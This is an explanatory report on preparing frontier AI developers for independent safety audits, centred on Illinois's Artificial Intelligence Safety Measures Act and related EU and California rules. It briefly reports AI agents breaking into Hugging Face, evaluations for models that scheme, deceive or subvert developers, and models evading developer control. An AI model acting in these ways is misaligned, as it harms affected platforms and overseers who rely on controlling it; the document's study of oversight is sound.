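# Preparing a frontier AI developer for its first mandatory safety audit: the governance structure and the time it takes to build

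## What an audit is and what it needs from the company

A frontier AI safety audit is an independent examination of whether a company that builds the most capable AI models meets stated requirements for controlling the dangers of its work. These companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each has published a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework as of May 2025. They also wrote that people outside the teams that carry out a framework, including the company's own directors, often cannot tell whether anyone is following it, which is the problem audits are meant to solve.

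Lawmakers began with disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) predicts that California will also need a stronger system of outside assessment. Illinois has gone further and will require the largest developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

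An audit is an examination by an independent party of whether an organisation meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The criteria might be a law's requirements or a company's published commitments, and they limit what the auditor can conclude. If she judges a developer against its own framework, she may conclude that it follows the framework without having a view on whether the framework is any good. Homewood and colleagues call the first question "compliance" and the second "adequacy". They prefer the word "review" for checks against voluntary standards and associate "audit" with legal duties and more formal procedures, but both have the same elements.

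*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an audit for this industry. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Testing only the public product is therefore not an audit under this definition, however good the tests are.

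### How an audit differs from other scrutiny

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Apollo Research, for example, tests whether models scheme against or deceive the people who use them. The result describes the model, whereas an auditor would want to know whether the company ran the evaluations it had promised, ran them on time, and acted on the results. Evaluations can supply evidence to an audit, but a developer whose models pass every evaluation could still have broken many of its commitments.

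Certification is closer to an audit and is usually based on one. An outside body confirms that a company meets a general standard and issues a certificate. Anthropic has one for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Because the criteria are meant for companies of every kind, the certificate does not show whether Anthropic tested a given model for biological risks before releasing it.

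In a government inspection, officials examine a company under the authority of the state. The closest equivalent in frontier AI is the testing that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do before some models are released. According to Brundage and colleagues, this testing uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed. However, developers take part voluntarily, whereas an inspection in the strict sense does not require the company's consent.

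Developers also publish their own reports, called system cards, which describe the properties and risks of a new AI system. Brundage and colleagues compare these to financial statements, which management writes and someone else should check.

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, did an early check of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's methods, evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review, which covered one risk report and not the whole company, among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

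### From requirement to conclusion

An audit depends on a chain of six links. An invented example, with invented figures, shows how they connect. In it, a company makes a simple commitment to release no model without a signed risk assessment.

| Link | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An obligation from outside the company | A law obliges developers to assess catastrophic risk before they deploy a model |
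| Commitment | The company's statement of how it will act | "We release no model without a signed risk assessment" |
| Control | A defined step, with an owner, that prevents or detects a breach of the commitment | The head of risk signs an assessment of the exact version, and the release manager checks the signature |
| Evidence | Records and observations from which an outsider can establish what happened | Signed assessments, times of signature, the log of the deployment system |
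| Finding | The result of comparing the evidence with the criteria | 37 of 40 releases followed the rule |
| Conclusion | The auditor's judgement on the whole | The company did not fully keep its commitment, for reasons that the auditor explains |

The auditor starts with the wording, such as whether "release" includes a preview for one large customer or a model that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers run portfolios of models, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship can reach accurate conclusions about it that don't hold for the company as a whole.

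Once the meaning is settled, she needs a list of releases. She takes it from the deployment log, because a release that was never assessed would be missing from the folder of signed assessments. For each of the 40 entries, she looks for an assessment, checks who signed it, compares the time of signature with the time of release, and confirms that the version assessed was the one released.

In one case the signature came two days after the release. In another the assessment described an earlier version, which engineers had since changed. A customer preview had no assessment at all, because the sales team did not think of it as a release. These are deviations, meaning instances in which people did not follow a requirement or control. The auditor now has to find out why each one happened and how much it mattered. The deviation rate of three out of 40, or 7.5 per cent, is not enough to settle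 this, because the preview may have been the most dangerous model of the year. Financial auditors face a similar judgement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of US listed companies, and its standard for auditing those companies' financial controls is *AS 2201*. Under that standard, a single "material weakness" (a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could slip through) rules out the conclusion that the controls are effective.

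### What the conclusion covers

Controls can fail in design or in operation. Design effectiveness is whether a control would meet its aim if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether they did so throughout a period. The customer preview points to a flaw in design, because the procedure gave nobody the task of catching releases that bypassed the release manager. The late signature is a failure of operation, because the step existed and someone skipped it. Auditors examine both, since evidence that staff performed a step is of little use if the step could not have worked. The American accountants' institute, AICPA (2019), defines an audit of internal control over financial reporting as an audit of design and operating effectiveness together.

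The conclusion can also apply to a single date or to a span of time. An opinion under AS 2201 covers the controls on one date, the end of the financial year. Auditors issue both kinds of report for firms that process other companies' data, such as payroll providers. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountants, explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a point in time, while a Type 2 report covers their design and operation over a stated period. The audit period is the span of time whose conduct an audit covers.

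Whether an audit covers a single day or a period matters greatly for a release rule. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At little more than three releases a year, an auditor would probably find none to examine on any single day. To conclude that the company followed the rule, she needs to examine a period, with records from its first day onwards. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion remains valid.

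Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, sets out two levels in common international use, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level, and she states positively that the company complied in all material respects. Limited assurance involves less work and a weaker statement, that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the company did not comply. For the release rule, limited assurance might rest on a conversation with the head of risk and a look at five assessments. For reasonable assurance, she would want the deployment log and a much fuller test of the releases in it.

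An audit is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes an audit as proof that there is no fraud, although the auditor has promised considerably less.

### What it means to be audit-ready

"Audit-ready" has no official definition in this field. A workable definition is that an outsider could reach a conclusion from existing records, without the company having to reconstruct them. A developer can be audit-ready even if its files clearly show that it broke three rules. If its staff need six weeks with old messages to work out who approved what, it is not audit-ready, even if the answer is favourable. Reconstructing records delays the audit and can make the records less reliable, because the people writing them know what the auditor hopes to find.

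Accountants set similar conditions before they will give assurance. The accounting firm MHA lists verifiable information, suitable criteria, and properly managed internal processes and controls. Homewood and colleagues point out that when there is too little material or the commitment is too vague, reviewers may have to report that they cannot determine whether the company complied.

A careful company that keeps no records is not audit-ready under this definition. Its researchers might test every model hard, argue about the results and twice in a year hold back a release that worries them, without writing any of this down. An auditor who interviews them may believe them, and she might have enough for some limited statement. But she could not establish that they assessed the March model before releasing it, or that they kept up these practices in a week when half the team was away.

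A company with few records could be safer than a competitor with extensive records, but its own directors are hardly better placed than the auditor to judge. They know that nothing has gone wrong so far, which is weak evidence that the control works. Similarly, under AS 2201, a material weakness in financial controls may exist even when the financial statements contain no material error.

It is harder to say whether a careless company with paperwork that looks perfect is audit-ready, and the answer depends on what is wrong with the paperwork. The documents may be genuine but empty, with the head of risk signing whatever arrives and the text hardly changing from one model to the next. Such a company is audit-ready, because an outsider can see from the files that the documents are empty. If the commitment requires only a signature, the auditor has to conclude that the company complied, and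 the commitment should be improved. If the commitment specifies what an assessment must contain, the auditor can record the recycled texts as deviations.

If staff wrote and backdated all the assessments in the week before the audit, the records would exist, but a conclusion drawn from them alone would be false. The definition should therefore require that staff create the records as they do the work, and that an outsider can check them against something the signatory does not control, such as the deployment log or the raw test output. For their second level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations and ask staff in several departments how the company makes decisions in practice. Even then, they consider an audit at this level less likely to detect deliberate deception than honest error. If a company successfully deceives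 its auditor, the result is what Homewood and colleagues call a false positive, which gives everyone who relies on it a false sense of security.

### Outside scrutiny of frontier developers by 2026

At the start of 2026, frontier developers already had a good deal of outside scrutiny, but it covered only parts of the company. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a firm that assesses offensive cyber capabilities, evaluated models. Security certificates such as ISO 27001, and SOC 2 reports on the handling of customer data, covered conventional information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance extended to organisation-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the developers' own frameworks. Brundage and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about the situation in December 2025. Most evaluators had the access of an ordinary user and rarely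 had more than a few weeks, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks, which model evaluations and certificates do not cover.

In November 2026 OpenAI widened outside assessors' access by signing agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It had come under pressure after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The assessors can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to test four claims, which are set out in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good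 Evaluators*. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Because Apollo will test stated claims using internal evidence, its work is closer to an audit than most earlier evaluations were. However, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The four organisations' assignments, as ITPro describes them, also cover only the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them, and not whether OpenAI as an organisation has kept the commitments in its own framework.

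## What the Illinois audit will test

The annual audit in Illinois will examine, among other things, whether the largest developers keep the commitments in their own frameworks. The audit is required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538), which lawyers often call by its bill number, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Several technology trade groups opposed the audit as premature because the field had no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards.

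### Which companies the law covers

The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework and an audit.

The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company can qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm also interprets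 the law as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use.

The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Bias and privacy are therefore outside the audit unless a developer includes them in its framework.

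### What the framework must contain

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. Section 10(a) lists ten matters on which the developer has to describe its approach:

1. how it builds national and international standards, and practices on which the industry agrees, into the framework;
2. the thresholds by which it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
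3. the mitigations it applies in response to those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. how it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering;
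8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures all of this happens;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The Act requires developers to describe their approach to each matter, but it sets no minimum standard for most of them, so developers choose their own thresholds and mitigations. A cautious developer may therefore end up with more duties than a careless one, because the law holds each company to what it has written. If the invented company from the previous section puts its rule about signed risk assessments into its framework, the rule becomes a legal duty, and each of the company's three faulty releases may be a breach. Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) warns developers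 of this liability when their practices diverge from their published commitments.

Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An auditor will therefore need to know which version applied on the date of each release.

### Who may audit, and what the auditor may see

Section 10(d) requires an audit "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify which standards apply to AI safety, and Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

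The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this condition by bringing in such experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials, require her to read them on its premises, and bind her to confidentiality. These restrictions could make her work difficult, since her report has to describe the nature of the information she reviewed. The access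 clause mentions "materials" but not interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor who needs these would be wise to write them into her contract.

### What the report must contain

The auditor's report must contain seven items. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. She must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, with recommended improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The other four items help readers judge the audit itself: the people who worked on it; their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them; the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed; and the lead auditor's signature.

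The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". In the invented example, one auditor might call it substantial compliance that 37 of 40 releases followed the rule. Another might decide that releasing a powerful model to a customer without any assessment was too serious a failure for the developer to be in substantial compliance. The Act also sets no level of assurance. An auditor who read five assessments and one who tested all 40 releases could both sign a report, and readers would have to check the description of the methodology to tell the difference.

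The assessment of internal controls is likely to take the most preparation. The auditor must complete it even if they find no deviations. A company might keep every commitment for a year because a few people are diligent, and its auditor could still report that it has no dependable way of keeping them. Unlike AS 2201, the American standard for financial controls, the Act doesn't require the auditor to conclude whether the controls are effective, so a report can find substantial compliance and still severely criticize the controls.

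It is less certain whether the auditor must test how the controls operated or only how the company designed them. A "detailed assessment" would normally include both, but an auditor who arrives soon after the controls begin could reasonably assess only their design, as long as she explains this limit.

The item on controls includes the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. It refers to "such implementation" without having mentioned any, but probably means implementation of Section 10, including the framework, by the company and its employees and contractors. A company can prove designation with a letter of appointment, but empowerment is harder to prove because the auditor needs to find out whether the head of risk could in fact stop a release, and whether she had the staff and information to know when to do so.

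The law firm Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine whether responsible staff have enough authority and resources (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It suggests a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, oversight by the board or one of its committees, documented escalation procedures, periodic internal reviews, and a controlled process for changing the framework. The Act prescribes none of these measures.

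### Whether the audit covers the whole Act

The auditor judges compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Many descriptions are broader. Latham & Watkins, Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) all describe an audit of compliance with the Act, and the Illinois Senate Democrats described one of "compliance with the law". Wilson Sonsini refers to an audit of the framework requirements, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

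The text supports a scope between these two descriptions. Within subsection (d), the Illinois General Assembly wrote "this Act" to define which published materials the auditor may see, and "this Section" to define what she audits. The difference looks deliberate. However, Section 10 contains several duties besides the framework:

- Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report, with machine-readable summaries of its risk assessments and their results.
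- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.
- When it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

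Incident reporting to the state (Section 15), the ownership disclosure statement (Section 18) and whistleblower protection (Section 20) are outside the auditor's mandate, and an auditor who checked only the framework would miss them.

The boundary is less firm in practice, because developers partly set the scope of their own audits. A developer's framework has to describe how it responds to incidents, and the developer has to follow it. If the framework promises a report to the authorities within 72 hours, a late report breaches the framework and so falls within the audit. The developer's anonymous reporting channel also falls within the audit if the developer presents it as part of its internal governance.

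Section 17 also gives a reason to read the audit's scope more broadly. Under that section, a federal regime may replace the Illinois one only if it requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", with requirements at least equivalent to those of the Act. This suggests that some drafters believed the Illinois audit already covered incident reporting. The clause defining the audit should probably carry more weight, but a developer could reasonably prepare its incident records for inspection anyway.

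### Compliance or adequacy

The audit mainly tests compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads it as checking whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The law firm Akerman agrees and calls the law narrow. Crowell & Moring describe a broader audit, in which auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations". Section 10(d) requires an annual audit and does not make developers wait for it before releasing a model, so it does not support the claim in PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) that companies must prove their systems safe before release.

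Suppose a framework allows deployment when a model refuses at least 80 per cent of dangerous requests about biology. An auditor may think this threshold is recklessly low. Under Section 10, she can check whether the company ran the test, whether the result was at least 80 per cent and whether the right person reviewed it. She can't report a deviation just because she would have chosen 99 per cent. By contrast, the federal bill in *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) would task licensed assessors with judging whether a framework is adequate.

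The Illinois audit can still raise questions of adequacy in two ways. First, to assess internal controls, the auditor has to consider whether they are good enough to make the company keep its commitments, which is a different question from whether those commitments are good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Second, the ban on misleading statements goes further. If the company has publicly claimed that its safeguards reduce biological risk to a negligible level, the auditor may have to examine whether it had reasonable grounds for the claim. The Act gives no method for selecting such claims, so it is uncertain how far auditors will pursue them.

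### Which period the first audit will cover

The framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028. From then on, a large frontier developer must "annually retain" an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly did not set the period the audit must cover or a due date for the first report. The 30-day limit for publication starts when the developer receives the report, and the auditor has no deadline for delivering it.

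Four readings are possible. Their names and the estimated report dates are inferences, not terms of the Act.

| Reading | What the first audit would examine | When controls must be running | Likely first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The framework and the design of controls on one date early in 2028 | By 1 January 2028, with almost no history | First half of 2028 |
| Part-year | Conduct from 1 January 2028 to a date such as 30 June | From 1 January 2028 | Second half of 2028 |
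| Full-year | Conduct throughout 2028 | From 1 January 2028 | First half of 2029 |
| Look-back | Conduct in 2027 under the duties already in force, and the new framework | From 1 January 2027 for those duties | First half of 2028 |

The snapshot reading fits the phrase "beginning on January 1, 2028" but suits the report's contents poorly. An auditor can hardly say whether a company "has substantially complied", or explain its deviations, when the duty is only a few days old. The look-back reading resembles ordinary auditing, where the auditor examines a completed year. But no company can breach the Illinois framework duty before it exists, so an audit of 2027 could cover only the remaining parts of Section 10.

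The part-year and full-year readings are more plausible. A full year matches the word "annually" and gives the auditor more to test. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, so the first six months of 2028 would contain only one or two. But with a full-year audit, the public would see no report until 2029. Section 25 penalises a developer that fails to have the audit performed, and it is unclear when the Attorney General could bring a case against a company that hired an auditor in December 2028 and was still waiting for the report.

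Unless the state sets the period an audit must cover, developers and auditors will probably choose it themselves and record it in the report. One company might then publish an audit of a single point in time and another an audit of a full year, and readers couldn't easily compare the results. The text also doesn't require each audit period to begin where the last one ended, so a company could have the first half of each year examined and leave the second half untested.

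The choice of reading has a limited effect on the design of controls. On every reading except the look-back, controls have to work by 1 January 2028, because the duty to implement and comply with the framework applies from that day, whether or not an auditor is present. A control that starts in March leaves no evidence for January and February, and any failure to comply in those months would still be a breach. The look-back reading would require records of transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements from 1 January 2027. Companies have reason to keep these anyway, because the duties bind them from that date.

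### Developers that qualify later

For a developer that first qualifies as large after the law takes effect, the duty to retain an auditor begins 90 days after it qualifies or on 1 January 2028, whichever is later. Clark Hill and the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both write "within 90 days", which wrongly turns the start of the duty into a deadline for hiring the auditor.

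A company that already trains frontier models and whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Its audit duty begins 90 days later, on 1 April. That delay applies only to the audit. The company has to publish and follow a framework as soon as it qualifies, so it needs to start work while it is still below the threshold. A company that already has the revenue may have less notice, because it can qualify on the day it starts training its first frontier model.

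### What applies from 1 January 2027

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the framework duty in Section 10(a) and the audit duty in Section 10(d) carry the later date. The transparency reports, internal-use summaries and rules on false statements in Section 10 therefore apply a year before the audit does. Three further sets of duties start at the same time:

- **Incident reports.** Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that it occurred. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
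- **Disclosure statement.** Large frontier developers need a current statement of ownership and contacts on file with the agency, and must pay a share of its costs, before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Frontier developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the Act. Large ones must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

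Law firms disagree about several of these dates. Wilson Sonsini, like the law's text, dates most provisions to 2027 and only the framework and audit to 2028. Cooley dates the whole law to 1 January 2028. A table in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection to 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, also dates transparency reporting to 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates whistleblower duties to 2027, but one of its sentences can be read as postponing incident reports by a year. A developer that relied on the later dates could break the law throughout 2027.

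The early start also means the Attorney General might try to enforce existing frameworks in 2027. Developers already have frameworks under California's law, which has applied since January 2026, and the Illinois penalty for failing to comply with one's own framework has no separate start date. A court would probably hold that no penalty can apply before the duty to comply begins. But a company that falsely claims in 2027 to be following its framework is already at risk under the rule on misleading statements.

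### Publication, penalties and the federal alternative

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

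State officials may see no more of the audit report than the public does. The National Law Review table lists the agency and the Attorney General as recipients of full reports, but the Act gives them access on request to the report "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

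The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. Levi and colleagues take this to mean the life of the model. But the audit concerns the whole company, so the phrase could mean any frontier model. On that reading, a developer that always has one deployed can never discard a report.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty when a large frontier developer fails to have the audit performed, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. An unfavourable audit report is not itself an offence. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The agency can separately impose $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Only the Attorney General, not private parties,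 can sue for the larger penalties.

A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, so fines alone are unlikely to worry a large developer. The published report could do more harm, because it shows the Attorney General, customers and other litigants where the company failed. Cooley warn that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

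A developer can also comply through an equivalent federal regime. The agency would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that matches the Illinois rules on incident reporting, addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and requires independent audits at least as strict. A developer that declares that it will use this route complies with Illinois law to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the Illinois Act. Wilson Sonsini notes that the safe harbours in California and New York cover only incident reporting. Because the federal standard must include audits, a developer using the Illinois route would still be audited, but under federal rules.

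### Guidance by December 2026

Neither the agency nor the Attorney General appears to have published guidance on the audit by December 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (September 2026) urges Congress to regulate AI but does not interpret the Illinois Act. New York had by then opened a portal for its own frontier AI law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

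The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights has proposed that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Section 10 doesn't require the agency to do so, but even a short document could settle the audit period and the meaning of substantial compliance. The legislature could also amend the Act. ICCTA (2026), the association of Illinois community college trustees, listed legislative sittings in November and December 2026 and expected another short session before the new General Assembly takes office on 13 January 2027.

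## Other audit demands that may reach the same companies

A developer preparing for the Illinois audit also has to allow for rules in the European Union and California, a bill in Congress and a pledge to the White House. The EU's rules are in force. California has passed two laws on AI auditing that take effect later, but its newest proposals and the federal bill may never become law. The pledge is not legally binding, but it has the earliest deadline, 31 December 2026.

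Other states add few audit requirements. Tam's *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, and attributes independent audits only to Illinois. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the clause before passage to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 still helps a company prepare. The ten matters it requires a framework to describe are almost the same as those on the Illinois list, so one framework can serve both states.

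### European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one, so the EU rules cover more models.

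Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, and its preamble allows either internal or independent external testing. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds requirements for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its models for systemic risk, in addition to testing them itself. A company may skip the independent tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the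 process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The company sends any evaluators' reports, along with its own, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

These are evaluations, not audits. But the Code also requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they have adhered to it. The company may do this itself. An Illinois auditor will ask a similar question about adherence, so a company that lists its commitments and finds evidence for each will have completed much of a dry run. The auditor will probably also ask for the written assessment. If it reports full adherence and the auditor finds three unassessed releases, the company will have to explain why its own check missed them.

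### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both bills regulate AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee presented a public list of auditors as preparation in case a later law required audits.

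"State law" probably means California law, because auditors must list the California laws they work under when they register. On that reading, an audit confined to the Illinois Act would not be covered, even if the auditor did all her work in San Francisco, but she would need to register if she also tested compliance with SB 53. The two states require nearly the same framework, so developers have good reason to have compliance with both laws tested in one audit. A company that wants to keep its auditor for several years should therefore choose one that can register by 2029.

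The two states' audit reports would also overlap. California requires the auditor to describe the scope, results and limits of her work, explain how to fix any deficiencies, and report whether the company followed its internal safety standards. She must also sign a statement of compliance and keep her reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

SB 813 adds a voluntary grade above registration. The agency can designate an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers gain little legal protection from using one. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered much more protection because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model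 took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

The clause on duplicate work may be more valuable. It directs the agency to accept audits and assessments that companies commissioned under substantially similar rules. An Illinois report might therefore count in California, but Mondaq notes that this isn't automatic and that someone would have to analyse the gaps between the two states' requirements.

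SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the IVO system. On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought publication of the application requirements and designation criteria forward to 1 May 2027. Mondaq's briefing gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the auditor registry opens. A developer that chooses its Illinois auditor in early 2027 will probably do so before California has designated any IVO.

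### California's proposal for mandatory oversight

The executive order also directed the agency to work with outside experts on stronger measures, including placing IVOs on site at frontier developers. Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

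IVOs would need a licence under this plan. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continually and give regulators unredacted findings. It is unclear which companies the standards would bind, because the governor's summary applies them to all AI companies, whereas UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models.

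Other recommendations would give an auditor more to test by requiring developers to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency, disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists these and a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund a public computing service.

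None of this is binding without new legislation. Lawmakers could propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". CalMatters reported that he specifically promised to put incident reporting and shutdown powers into law, but he made no equally specific promise about audits. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under existing powers.

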